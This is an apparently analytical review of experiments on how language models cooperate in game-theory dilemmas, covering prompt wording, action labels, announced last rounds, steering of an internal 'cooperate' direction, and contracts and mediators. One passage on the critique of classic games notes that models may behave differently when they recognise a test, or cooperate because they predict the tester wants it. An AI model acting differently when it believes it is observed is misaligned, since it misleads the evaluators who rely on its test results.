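The researchers call this measure one-shot cooperation, which they define as cooperating with a stranger one does not expect to meet again. But they took it from the opening rounds of matches with new partners, and those matches could continue. The prospect of later rounds can give even a selfish agent good reason to cooperate.

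It is also unclear how much the agents had learned. Each tournament kept the same structure throughout, and the percentages average over all its matches, including the earliest, when agents had no experience. If the effect came from experience, it should be absent in the first match and grow afterwards, whereas an effect present from the start was probably caused by the description of the tournament. A cleaner test would let agents play under both conditions combined and then have them all play the same one-shot game without teams.

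### A curriculum that lowered payoffs

Experience in the prompt can also make things worse. In their second experiment, Madmoun and Lahlou had groups of four language models play a sequence of practice games, starting with three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas for two and then four players, followed by a short public goods game. The final game was a ten-round public goods game with punishment, in which a player could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. After each practice game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the results and wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the players' prompts from then on.

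| Practice before the final game | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| Same games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full sequence | 153.6 |
| Full sequence, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full sequence lowered payoffs by 27.4% compared with no practice. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to "learned pessimism", meaning that the models learned that cooperation fails in very short games and wrongly applied that lesson to a longer one.

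The researchers tested this idea with neutral lessons. Players went through the same games but received only generic advice, such as to consider their options carefully. Payoffs rose to 251.1, and the share of reasoning the researchers classed as pessimistic fell from 62% to under 5%. The harm therefore came from the lessons, not from playing the games.

But the lessons also contained strategic advice, not just disappointing results. One lesson, written after the four-player Prisoner's Dilemma, included the claim that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". A player in the final game then justified defecting at once in almost the same words. This looks more like a model following written advice where it no longer applied than like pessimism formed by experience. A later lesson even limited its advice to games without punishment, but the final game had punishment.

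The payoffs also depend on punishment as well as on cooperation. Players received 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them equally among the four. Each token contributed therefore added 0.6 to the group's total, and over ten rounds

average payoff = 200 + 0.6 × (average tokens contributed) − (average losses from punishment).

Each player would have ended with 200 tokens if pessimism had made everyone contribute nothing and nobody had punished anyone. After the full sequence, players had an average of 153.6, so punishment must have reduced average payoffs by at least 46 tokens. The researchers report that contributions fell fastest in this condition, and pessimistic players may have provoked the punishment by withholding theirs. But players without practice also punished one another. One of them, whose group contributed about 12 tokens a round, described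 heavy punishment in its reasoning. We therefore cannot tell from the average payoffs how much of their fall came from lower contributions and how much, if any, came from extra punishment.

By the same formula, players with neutral lessons must have contributed at least 85 of their 200 tokens to reach 251.1. Yet the paper lists a 0.0% cooperation rate for them, as it does for the full sequence. That rate cannot mean that nobody contributed, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

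The baseline of 211.7 is also not very firm. In a separate experiment with the same rules and no practice, the average payoff was 184.4. Using that as the baseline would reduce the harm from 27.4% to about 17%. When players in that experiment could send one word before each round, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but payoffs fell to 127.5 because players lost more to punishment. So in this game, players can cooperate more and still earn less.

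The study gives good evidence that a few sentences of strategic advice can carry defection from short games into a longer one. It is weaker evidence about the effect of experience itself, since the players apparently knew of the earlier games only through the lessons. Showing them the raw record of moves would help separate the effect of experience from that of advice. Madmoun and Lahlou note that they did not try a sequence that starts with games where cooperation succeeds, so it is unclear whether good experiences would carry over as readily as bad advice did.

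## How wording and labels control cooperation

Renaming a game's actions can change how language models play it, as written advice did in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment. A model trained to cooperate in one repeated game may cooperate in a new one because the incentives are similar or because an action is again called "Cooperate".

A test that keeps the familiar words can therefore overstate transfer, since a model that has only learned to choose a particular word will pass. Changing the words can understate transfer, because a model willing to cooperate may be unable to tell from a table of numbers which action is cooperative. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that did well on famous named games. The model found good strategies for only 34% of unnamed games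 with two actions per player, and for 2% of those with five. These were zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the result concerns competence, not cooperation. Models in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) did better, choosing equilibrium actions 91% of the time on average when the researchers removed the story and left only the formal game.

### The same payoffs in different words

Two descriptions of a game are payoff-equivalent if they differ only in their wording. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to reanalyse an experiment by Lorè and Heydari. GPT-4 never cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma described as a business meeting, but cooperated 98.7% of the time when the same game was described as a conversation between friends, according to rates read off the published charts. In a game where cooperating was also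 the selfish choice, it always cooperated under both descriptions.

Newer models can be less sensitive to the story that frames a game and still very sensitive to other wording. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Switching between standard, moral and risk-based descriptions moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 percentage points and that of three other models by 3 to 9. But rewriting the same persona in a more descriptive format cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98% to 23%. When GPT-5.2 played four fixed programs instead of a copy of itself, this rewrite moved its cooperation by only 27 points on average. In self-play, each copy also reacts to changes in the other's moves, so testing a model against copies of itself can exaggerate the effect of wording.

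Even showing the payoffs as numbers can affect cooperation. In *GT-HarmBench*, adding them to a realistic story made some models, including models in the GPT-5 family, choose the best joint outcome 15 to 30 percentage points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, varied words and payoffs separately. In half the prompts, Ong swapped the payoffs so that "cooperate" became the action that gains at the partner's expense. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which two older models, after reasoning, opened a repeated game with the action that was cooperative by its payoffs:

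| Wording | GPT-4o, usual payoffs | GPT-4o, swapped | Mistral-Nemo, usual payoffs | Mistral-Nemo, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named; "cooperate" and "defect" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Game not named; same action names | 100% | 35% | 90% | 15% |
| Actions called X and Y | 95% | 100% | 89% | 75% |

When the prompt named the game, both models chose the action labeled "cooperate" even though the payoffs now made it defection. When the actions were labeled X and Y, the models mostly cooperated under either set of payoffs, so they did not need the word "cooperate" to choose cooperation. However, the first rule in the prompt always described the cooperative outcome, so a preference for whichever action the rules mentioned first could have produced the same result.

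### From Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) removed the familiar cues one at a time. They used four models from 2024, none specially trained on the game: Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and answered with a single word.

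The original prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and stated that mutual defection was its equilibrium. The researchers first deleted that statement, then replaced the game's name with a neutral description of a two-player task. Next they doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Finally they renamed the actions Circle and Square.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
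|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated until the action names changed. Their cooperation rates then fell to between 36% and 52%, closer to random choice than to steady defection, and varied widely between runs. The smallest model defected when the game was named but cooperated at least half the time when the name was removed, even though the actions were still called Cooperate and Defect.

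The larger models' cooperation was also less rigid than the table suggests. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 70B almost always defected, and the two Qwen models cooperated at most 22% and 15% of the time on average. All three also defected in nearly every round against the small Llama model, which defected itself. The word "Cooperate" seems to have made cooperation the default, but step-by-step reasoning or a partner that defected could override it.

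Lekeas and Stamatopoulos go too far in calling the constant cooperation a failure to play the equilibrium. The prompt asked for the most points over many rounds and announced no end, and cooperating can be the best policy in such a game, according to the calculation in the first section.

They also generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and actions labeled Circle and Square. In the six that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Weaker incentives probably don't explain the drop. In four of the six games, the continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation with an unforgiving partner is 0.5 or less for both players, no higher than in the named game. But all six games gave the two players different payoffs, which may have made the cooperative outcome harder to spot.

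The low rates also aren't evidence of calculated self-interest, since Qwen 72B's choices came close to equilibrium frequencies in only 42% of the 48 games, and Llama 70B's in none. Newer models may behave differently from all four. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that every modern model tested defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The late pull towards "Cooperate"

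A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which converts the activity after an earlier layer into the probabilities it would give for the next word. In the 32-layer Llama 8B, "Defect" was more likely than "Cooperate" for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95%, before the final layer cut it to 39%. In the two largest models, it also rose late, to 97%, but ended at 82% (Llama 70B) and 59% (Qwen 72B).

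The researchers call this rise a cooperative override. It also appeared in Llama 8B before instruction tuning, where the final layer didn't reverse it, so the rise probably comes from the pretraining text. In the small model, it occurred in all four versions of the game with the labels Cooperate and Defect, but not with Circle and Square.

The researchers isolated a direction, meaning a particular pattern of internal activity, and fixed its strength at one layer. As they raised the strength from −30 to +30, the probability of "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0% to 92.5%, and the model's text stayed fluent. Adding random directions had only erratic effects. This is good causal evidence that the pattern can control the small model's choice.

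The experiment is much weaker evidence about why the larger models cooperated. The researchers intervened only on Llama 8B, which defects in the named game, so they never removed the pattern from a model that was cooperating. When they repeated the extraction with new prompts, they got directions almost unrelated to the original, and fixing the strength of those directions had little effect on the model's choice. In the stag hunt, strengthening the original direction made the model favour the hare, which is the safe choice rather than the cooperative one, so the direction doesn't represent a general disposition to cooperate.

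The link between the late rise and behaviour is also doubtful. Llama 8B's internal pattern stayed the same when the game lost its name, although its behaviour changed completely. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the final probabilities rank the models in the same order as their cooperation after step-by-step reasoning, but they treat Llama 70B as fully cooperative in that condition, when by their own measure it almost always defected.

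### Larger numbers and other languages

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether models' behaviour also stays the same. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an announced length of ten rounds, in which they tried to minimise penalties. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000.

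Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, played copies of themselves in five languages. Each player received a line describing it as cooperative or selfish. The models played every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games.

Scale changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. An earlier version of the study, with three older models, suggested that higher stakes generally made models more cooperative, but this doesn't hold for the newer models. When no penalty in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when called selfish than when called cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative.

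It isn't always a mistake for a model to change its choice when all the penalties are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a model values cooperating as much as avoiding 1 point of penalty, whatever the scale. If only the current round counts, it will cooperate when the penalties are multiplied by 0.1, because defecting saves at most 0.4 points, and defect when they are multiplied by 10, because defecting saves at least 20. A model that values its partner's points in proportion to its own would act the same at both scales. Han and colleagues accept that their prediction of no change applies only to agents that care only about the stated penalties.

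To see whether the models' strategies changed along with their cooperation rates, Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Some records fit one rule exactly, and others, such as ten rounds of mutual cooperation, fit several. When several rules fit, a small neural network trained on simulated games chose among them, and when none fit, it chose among all four. The network classified 98.5% of simulated test games correctly, but they take its labels for real games to mean only that a player's moves resemble a rule. The mix of strategies changed with scale. The models' next moves also generally depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, which tit-for-tat would not produce.

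The effect of scale depended strongly on the prompt's language, but the translations also differed in their instructions. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward. A model that took this to mean choosing the highest number would always cooperate, since cooperating brings a penalty of 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. Cooperation in those two languages could therefore result from the confused instruction.

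### The case against classic games

Drawing on results like these, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, argues that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is unlikely to reveal how advanced agents will behave. It says that models react to details of framing unrelated to the incentives. Famous games also appear in training data, so a model may repeat what people have written about them. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is easier when the scenario is unlike anything they meet in use. A model may cooperate in a textbook dilemma because it predicts that the tester wants it to.

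Renaming a game doesn't always prevent a model from recognising it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that models often identified a disguised game from its rules alone, though far less often when the disguise was a story. Even a model that doesn't recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma can still recognise that a table of points is probably a test.

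The Foundation also worries that models cooperate because they are bad at strategy. This is now less of a concern for models that reliably find the selfish move, but a model can give the standard answer to a famous game and still be unable to work out an unfamiliar one.

The Foundation proposes breaking cooperation down into capabilities (what an agent can do, such as predicting how others will respond) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as keeping a commitment or helping others even when this leaves it worse off). Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks, so that no single wording decides the result, and separately establish how it affects outcomes when agents interact. One property on the Foundation's list, whether an agent assumes that its reputation will matter, is directly relevant to whether cooperation carries over to new settings, because an agent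 that always assumes this may cooperate with a stranger even when nobody is watching.

These measurements would also rely on prompts, so wording and test awareness could distort them. The Foundation concedes that neglected or badly defined properties might undermine the analysis. It still considers simulated dilemmas useful for checking whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes. Simple games also let an experimenter change one word or one number and know exactly how that affects the incentives.

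### A matched set of prompts

The following design uses that advantage to separate words from incentives. The basic prompt could read:

> You and another player each choose Circle or Square at the same time. If both choose Circle, each gets 3 points. If both choose Square, each gets 1. If one chooses Circle and the other Square, the first gets 0 and the second gets 5. After each round there is a 90% chance of another round with the same player. Try to earn as many points as you can.

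This is the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. Circle is the helpful action, meaning the one that gives the other player more points whatever that player chooses. A second version rearranges the same four numbers to change only the incentives. Both players get 5 if they both choose Circle and 0 if they both choose Square. If they differ, the one who chose Circle gets 3 and the other gets 1. In this game, known as Harmony, Circle is best for both players, so even a purely selfish player should choose it.

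Each game then appears with three sets of labels. The helpful action is called Cooperate and the other Defect, or the two names are swapped, or the actions are Circle and Square. Different agents should choose the helpful action in the first round at these rates:

| Game and labels | Follows the word "Cooperate" | Reads the payoffs and cooperates | Maximises points in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
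| Prisoner's Dilemma, usual labels | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, swapped labels | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shapes | About 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Harmony, usual labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmony, swapped labels | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmony, shapes | About 50% | 100% | 100% |

The 50% rates are based on each shape standing for the helpful action half the time. The order of the actions and of the payoff rules should also vary. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its main experiment did not take this precaution. The middle column covers both concern for the partner and long-run self-interest, because another round is likely.

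With both the usual and the swapped labels, an experimenter can split the helpful choices into two parts:

effect of the payoffs = (usual rate + swapped rate) / 2

effect of the word = (usual rate − swapped rate) / 2

Suppose training raises a model's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 60% to 96% with the usual labels, but lowers it from 50% to 20% when the labels are swapped. The average of the two rates rises only from 55% to 58%, while half the difference between them, which measures the effect of the labels, rises from 5 to 38 points. A test with only the usual labels would show a gain of 36 points, 33 of which come from the model's stronger response to the labels.

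If the trained model chooses Circle and Square about equally often, it may be unwilling to cooperate or unable to read the payoffs. If it also chooses at random in Harmony, it has probably not understood the game. A quiz before play can also check understanding. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used one, and called the actions "project green" and "project blue". The experimenter can then repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with two true statements added: Circle always gives the other player more points, and Square always earns the model more in the current round. If the model now chooses Circle, the test with shapes alone underestimated its willingness to cooperate.

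## One-shot games and announced last rounds

The matched prompts described above state a 90% chance of another round. If the experimenter announces that the current round is the last, nobody can retaliate, and an agent that learned to cooperate only to avoid retaliation should defect.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train AI agents on repeated social dilemmas, have them play one-shot dilemmas, and compare them with copies without that training. Searches of research preprints found no study that did all three, though one may exist elsewhere.

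The closest evidence on one-shot games comes from a fine-tuning experiment in *The Memory Curse*, where Liu and colleagues compared Mistral-7B before and after training on reasoning about long-run consequences. In the trust game, which was not in the training data, cooperation rose from 34.8% to 100% when the model could see 80 past rounds. But all the games were repeated, and the published comparison includes only models that could see at least two past rounds.

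Hiding all earlier rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma sharply reduced cooperation in most models without this training. Six of the seven models tested cooperated less than 55% of the time, and Gemma-3-12B did so only 2.7% of the time. When they could see one earlier round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues liken the no-history condition to one-shot play, but it hides past rounds without removing future ones. The lack of visible history also can't fully explain the drop, because Gemma with a one-round memory cooperated in essentially every round, including the first, when there was no history to see. Perhaps Gemma defected because something in the no-history prompt implied that nobody's moves would be remembered.

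### The same round with and without a future

*Coopshift*, published in October 2026, tests more directly how models behave when there are no future rounds. Liu and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family had one checkpoint taken after pretraining, one after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and one after further preference or reward training. The models played seven games, with 84 sets of payoffs in all.

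In the paired test introduced in the first section, a model made a single decision in round 41 of a game, with only the instructions about the future changing. The record of earlier play was either empty or showed 2, 10 or 40 rounds of a scripted pattern, such as everyone cooperating or only the partners cooperating. Because the continuing version also mentioned later visibility and long-run points, the results measure the effect of all three changes together. These are averages over the three training stages:

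| Game | Cooperative choice | Last round | 99% chance of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common resource | Take a small amount | 43.9% | 59.0% |
| Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma | Pay to help the others | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 72.9% | 75.1% |
| Trust game | Invest, or return money | 73.9% | 75.4% |
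| Public goods game | Contribute | 73.7% | 73.2% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Claim a high amount (scale of 0 to 100) | 53.2 | 40.7 |

In one version of the common resource game, each of three players gets 3.3 points if all of them take a small amount and 2.7 if all take a large one. A player who takes the large amount while the others take the small one gets 4.2. Removing future rounds made models less likely to take the small amount, by 15 percentage points on average. The drop was 6 percentage points in pretrained models, 14 after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 25 after preference or reward training.

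In five of the other games, the instructions changed cooperation by 3 points or less. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the one who claims less earns a bonus at the other's expense. The effect was reversed in this game, with the models claiming less when they expected play to continue, although continuation gives players a reason to keep their claims high.

### Disposition or inattention

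In the last round of the public goods game, a player gets back only 0.4 to 0.8 of each point it contributes, yet the models contributed 73.7% of the time. A model might do this deliberately because it values the other players' points. A model that overlooks the sentence about future rounds would also keep contributing, for whatever reason it usually does. Both models would contribute the same amount with and without future rounds, so we can't tell from that comparison alone which explanation is right.

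Changing the payoffs can help test whether a model cares about the group, because a model that does should contribute more when each contribution does the group more good. In the 200-round games, Liu and colleagues lowered the return on each contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4. Contributions fell by about 3 percentage points among pretrained models and about 10 among the others. The pretrained models' contributions seem to have depended little on the payoffs, so their steadiness is poor evidence of concern for the group.

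A second public goods test in *Coopshift* suggests that inattention may also explain some of the later checkpoints' behaviour. In this test, the models wrote a short rationale before choosing. When they saw no record of earlier play, models with preference or reward training contributed about 63% of the time if another round was likely and 47% if the round was the last. For models fine-tuned only on demonstrations, the rates were about 58% and 52%. In the first test, which didn't ask for a rationale, the prospect of another round had lowered contributions by 4 points among models with preference or reward training and raised them by 2.5 points among the demonstration-only models. Writing a rationale may have made the models take the announcement into account, but the two tests also used different payoffs, which could explain the change instead.

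Cooperation can also stay the same because the test gives models no reason to change. When Pal and colleagues lowered the continuation probability from 0.99 to 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept their original strategies. Llama cooperated until its partner defected, then never cooperated again. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a partner who plays this way still earns as much as defecting at 0.5, so Llama had no need to change. Claude's strategy was more forgiving, and a selfish partner could have exploited it at every probability tested. Both models also cooperated in an announced last round, so neither was simply maximising its points.

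A last-round test also requires the model to know which round is the last. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) scored cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. The corrected version explains that every game lasted 15 rounds but the prompts never mentioned an end. Models that cooperated 89% to 95% of the time had no way of knowing when the game would end, so they were not ignoring it.

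### From one decision to 200 rounds

*Coopshift* also measured how often each checkpoint cooperated in a single decision and in 200 rounds against copies of itself. The single-decision prompts mentioned no past or future rounds, so they did not state that the game was one-shot. They are closer to an opening move with no information than to an announced last round.

In three games, models with preference or reward training cooperated more than their predecessors in single decisions but less in repeated play, where they could see up to forty past rounds. In the public goods game, they cooperated 8.6 percentage points more in single decisions and 0.8 points less in repeated play. The corresponding differences were 3.5 points more and 7.1 less in the common resource game, and 2.7 more and 7.3 less in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Only in the Volunteer's Dilemma did the gap move in this direction for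 all seven model families. The public goods result varied so much between families that its average means little by itself.

A reversal like this is possible because a single decision reveals only how a model opens, while repeated play depends mostly on how it responds. Suppose two copies of a model open by cooperating 80% of the time, then cooperate with probability 0.9 after the partner has cooperated and 0.2 after it has defected. Their long-run cooperation rate *p* satisfies

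*p* = 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*),

which gives about 67%. A second model opens by cooperating only 70% of the time but forgives a defection with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. Its long-run rate is 80%. The first model looks more cooperative in a single decision, and the second is more cooperative in every later stretch of the game.

The trained checkpoints cooperated less when they saw more of the past, an effect Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. Across the six games with two possible actions, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of about 8 percentage points after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 11 after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in both groups in all seven model families. In pretrained models, it fell by only about 1 point on average and rose in five families.

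In *The Memory Curse*, asking models to reason before choosing often made cooperation decline more steeply. Reasoning reduced Llama 3.3's cooperation most in a game where, with 80 rounds in view, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models use the extra text to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

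Models appear to respond to earlier play even in a round they know is the last. *Coopshift*'s second public goods test either showed or hid records from real games. In an announced last round, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points among models fine-tuned on demonstrations and by 12 among those with further training. An agent that only maximizes its own payoff should contribute nothing in a last round, whatever the others did before. Responding to the record fits better with conditional cooperation, as with the agent in the first section that copies its partner's last move. The evidence is tentative because the effect varied widely between model families and hiding the records also shortened the prompt.

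### Last rounds by developer

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The cooperation games, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, had ten rounds, and the prompts stated this. The actions were labeled with neutral letters that changed between trials.

Among Anthropic's frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 56.3% of last rounds, Opus 4.6 in 56.9% and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9%. Affonso gives 10% to 20% as the usual range for people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through the ninth, then dropped to zero in the tenth and last. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

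Gemini 3 Pro evidently used the announcement. Its cooperation resembles that of an agent maximising long-run points, and its reasoning changed at the same moment, from frequent mentions of trust and reputation to words such as "strategic" and "defect". Its overall cooperation rate, 56.2%, does not reveal this and was higher than that of many models that cooperated for other reasons or for none. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a game where players choose an amount rather than one of two actions. An agent departed slightly from cooperation in the second-to-last round, then chose exactly the amount that maximised its own payoff in the last.

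Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, partly because their reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But their behaviour also fits a habit of reciprocating. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after it had defected. Its opponents were simple programs, some of which always defected. If *x* is the share of opponents that cooperated in round nine, a model following its usual habit in round ten would cooperate at a rate of

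0.928*x* + 0.045(1 − *x*).

This equals the observed 56.9% when *x* is about 59%. If about 59% of opponents cooperated in round nine, Opus 4.6 played the last round like any other.

Claude's rate of cooperation with a cooperative partner in a last round could therefore be much higher than 57%. The 57% is also not evidence of general concern for the other player, since an agent that strongly valued its partner's points would cooperate even after a defection. Affonso acknowledges that the models may simply not have been inclined to apply backward induction.

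The frontier models also completed only one trial against each program in each game, so small differences between them mean little, though a drop to zero is harder to dismiss. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since superseded all the frontier models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A search found no comparable last-round test of their successors, which may behave quite differently. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time overall, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time.

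### Near-total defection in one-shot dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far less cooperation when newer models played only once. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the older GPT-4o. Each model played itself and every other model in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and a Traveler's Dilemma.

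All the models except GPT-4o defected consistently, most often 100% of the time. The defecting models included two that answered without a reasoning mode, Qwen and one of the Gemini versions, so reasoning training alone can't explain the result. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. This may not reflect kindness, because in some cases GPT-4o worked out that one action was always better and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

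Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four Anthropic frontier models in Affonso's comparison, all of which cooperated in 69% to 71.5% of choices over ten-round games. One difference is that players in a one-shot game have no earlier moves to reciprocate. Another is that Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. When Pal and colleagues added almost the same instruction to their prompts, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost every time, even though their game was repeated.

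CoopEval's one-shot results are therefore good evidence of what these models do when asked to pursue points, as an agent bargaining for a client might be, but weak evidence of what they would do without that goal. Tewolde and colleagues chose this instruction because a game is a true dilemma only if its payoffs include everything the player cares about.

### Changing the rules

Tewolde and colleagues then let the same models play the same dilemmas under four kinds of added rules. Under repetition, two players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had behaved before. One version of the reputation rules also showed the records of the new partner's earlier partners.

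Under mediation, each player can let a third party choose its action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent then gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. Under contracts, players agree on payments beforehand. For example, if each player who defects must pay the other 2 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector brings 0 + 2 = 2 points instead of the 1 from mutual defection, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

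The scores below average all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common:

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, no added rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
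| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

More information about reputations lowered the score. A higher continuation probability under reputation also lowered it, although it should make a good record more valuable. Under repetition, changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 had no clear effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With these payoffs, a selfish player does better by cooperating with an unforgiving partner whenever that probability is above 0.5, so had no reason to respond to the change.

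Tewolde and colleagues argue for changing the rules because kindness instilled by prompts or fine-tuning depends on users and developers wanting a kind agent. If users prefer the agent that earns them the most, kind agents will lose out in one-shot dilemmas. In their simulated selection without added rules, the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, disappeared and everyone's payoff fell. With added rules, the same selection process raised cooperation because cooperating had become the profitable choice. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of self-interest, so this approach does not require them to care about others.

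However, mediation requires a third party that everyone trusts, and contracts require payments that someone can enforce. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of rule makes cooperation an equilibrium (for repetition and reputation, only if another round is likely enough). But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too, so the theory does not guarantee the cooperation that the scores after selection might suggest. Since the models received no training between conditions, the results do not show whether an agent used to contracts would keep cooperating without one.

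### Training dispositions

The case for training dispositions rests on encounters that such rules don't cover. An agent may deal with a stranger only once, with no mediator, contract or record, and the stranger must then rely on how the agent is inclined to act.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) give some evidence in *Social Priors* that fine-tuning can change such inclinations. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of about 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, about how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks and settings and differed only in the users' main motive, which was to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit them in the antisocial set.

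The copies then played the trust game as the first player and could send up to $10. Prosocial copies sent more to unfamiliar people than antisocial copies. They also gave more on average to users of AI assistants when the users could not send anything back, though the amount antisocial copies gave varied considerably between training runs. The training documents described people's motives rather than moves in a game, so what the copies learned carried over to a new kind of decision.

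Both the prosocial and the antisocial copies of Qwen sent more to players they knew nothing about than the original model did, so the antisocial training had not made the model less generous. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo, a model from another family. The original OLMo sent $2.30 to an unfamiliar person, the prosocial copies $3.40 and the antisocial copies $1.10. Prosocial training thus seems to have made OLMo more generous, and antisocial training less.

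A trained disposition can also be exploited. When a record showed that the other player had kept nearly everything in ten earlier exchanges, prosocial Qwen copies still sent $4.30 on average, while antisocial ones sent almost nothing. After a record of three such exchanges, both sent nothing, so the prosocial copies could be cautious but were not consistently so. This supports part of the argument for changing the rules, because such an agent would lose money to anyone willing to exploit it.

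The two approaches can work together. Contracts or repeated dealings could protect a cooperative agent from exploitation, and its disposition would matter in the encounters they don't cover.

### Why comparing released models does not identify the cause

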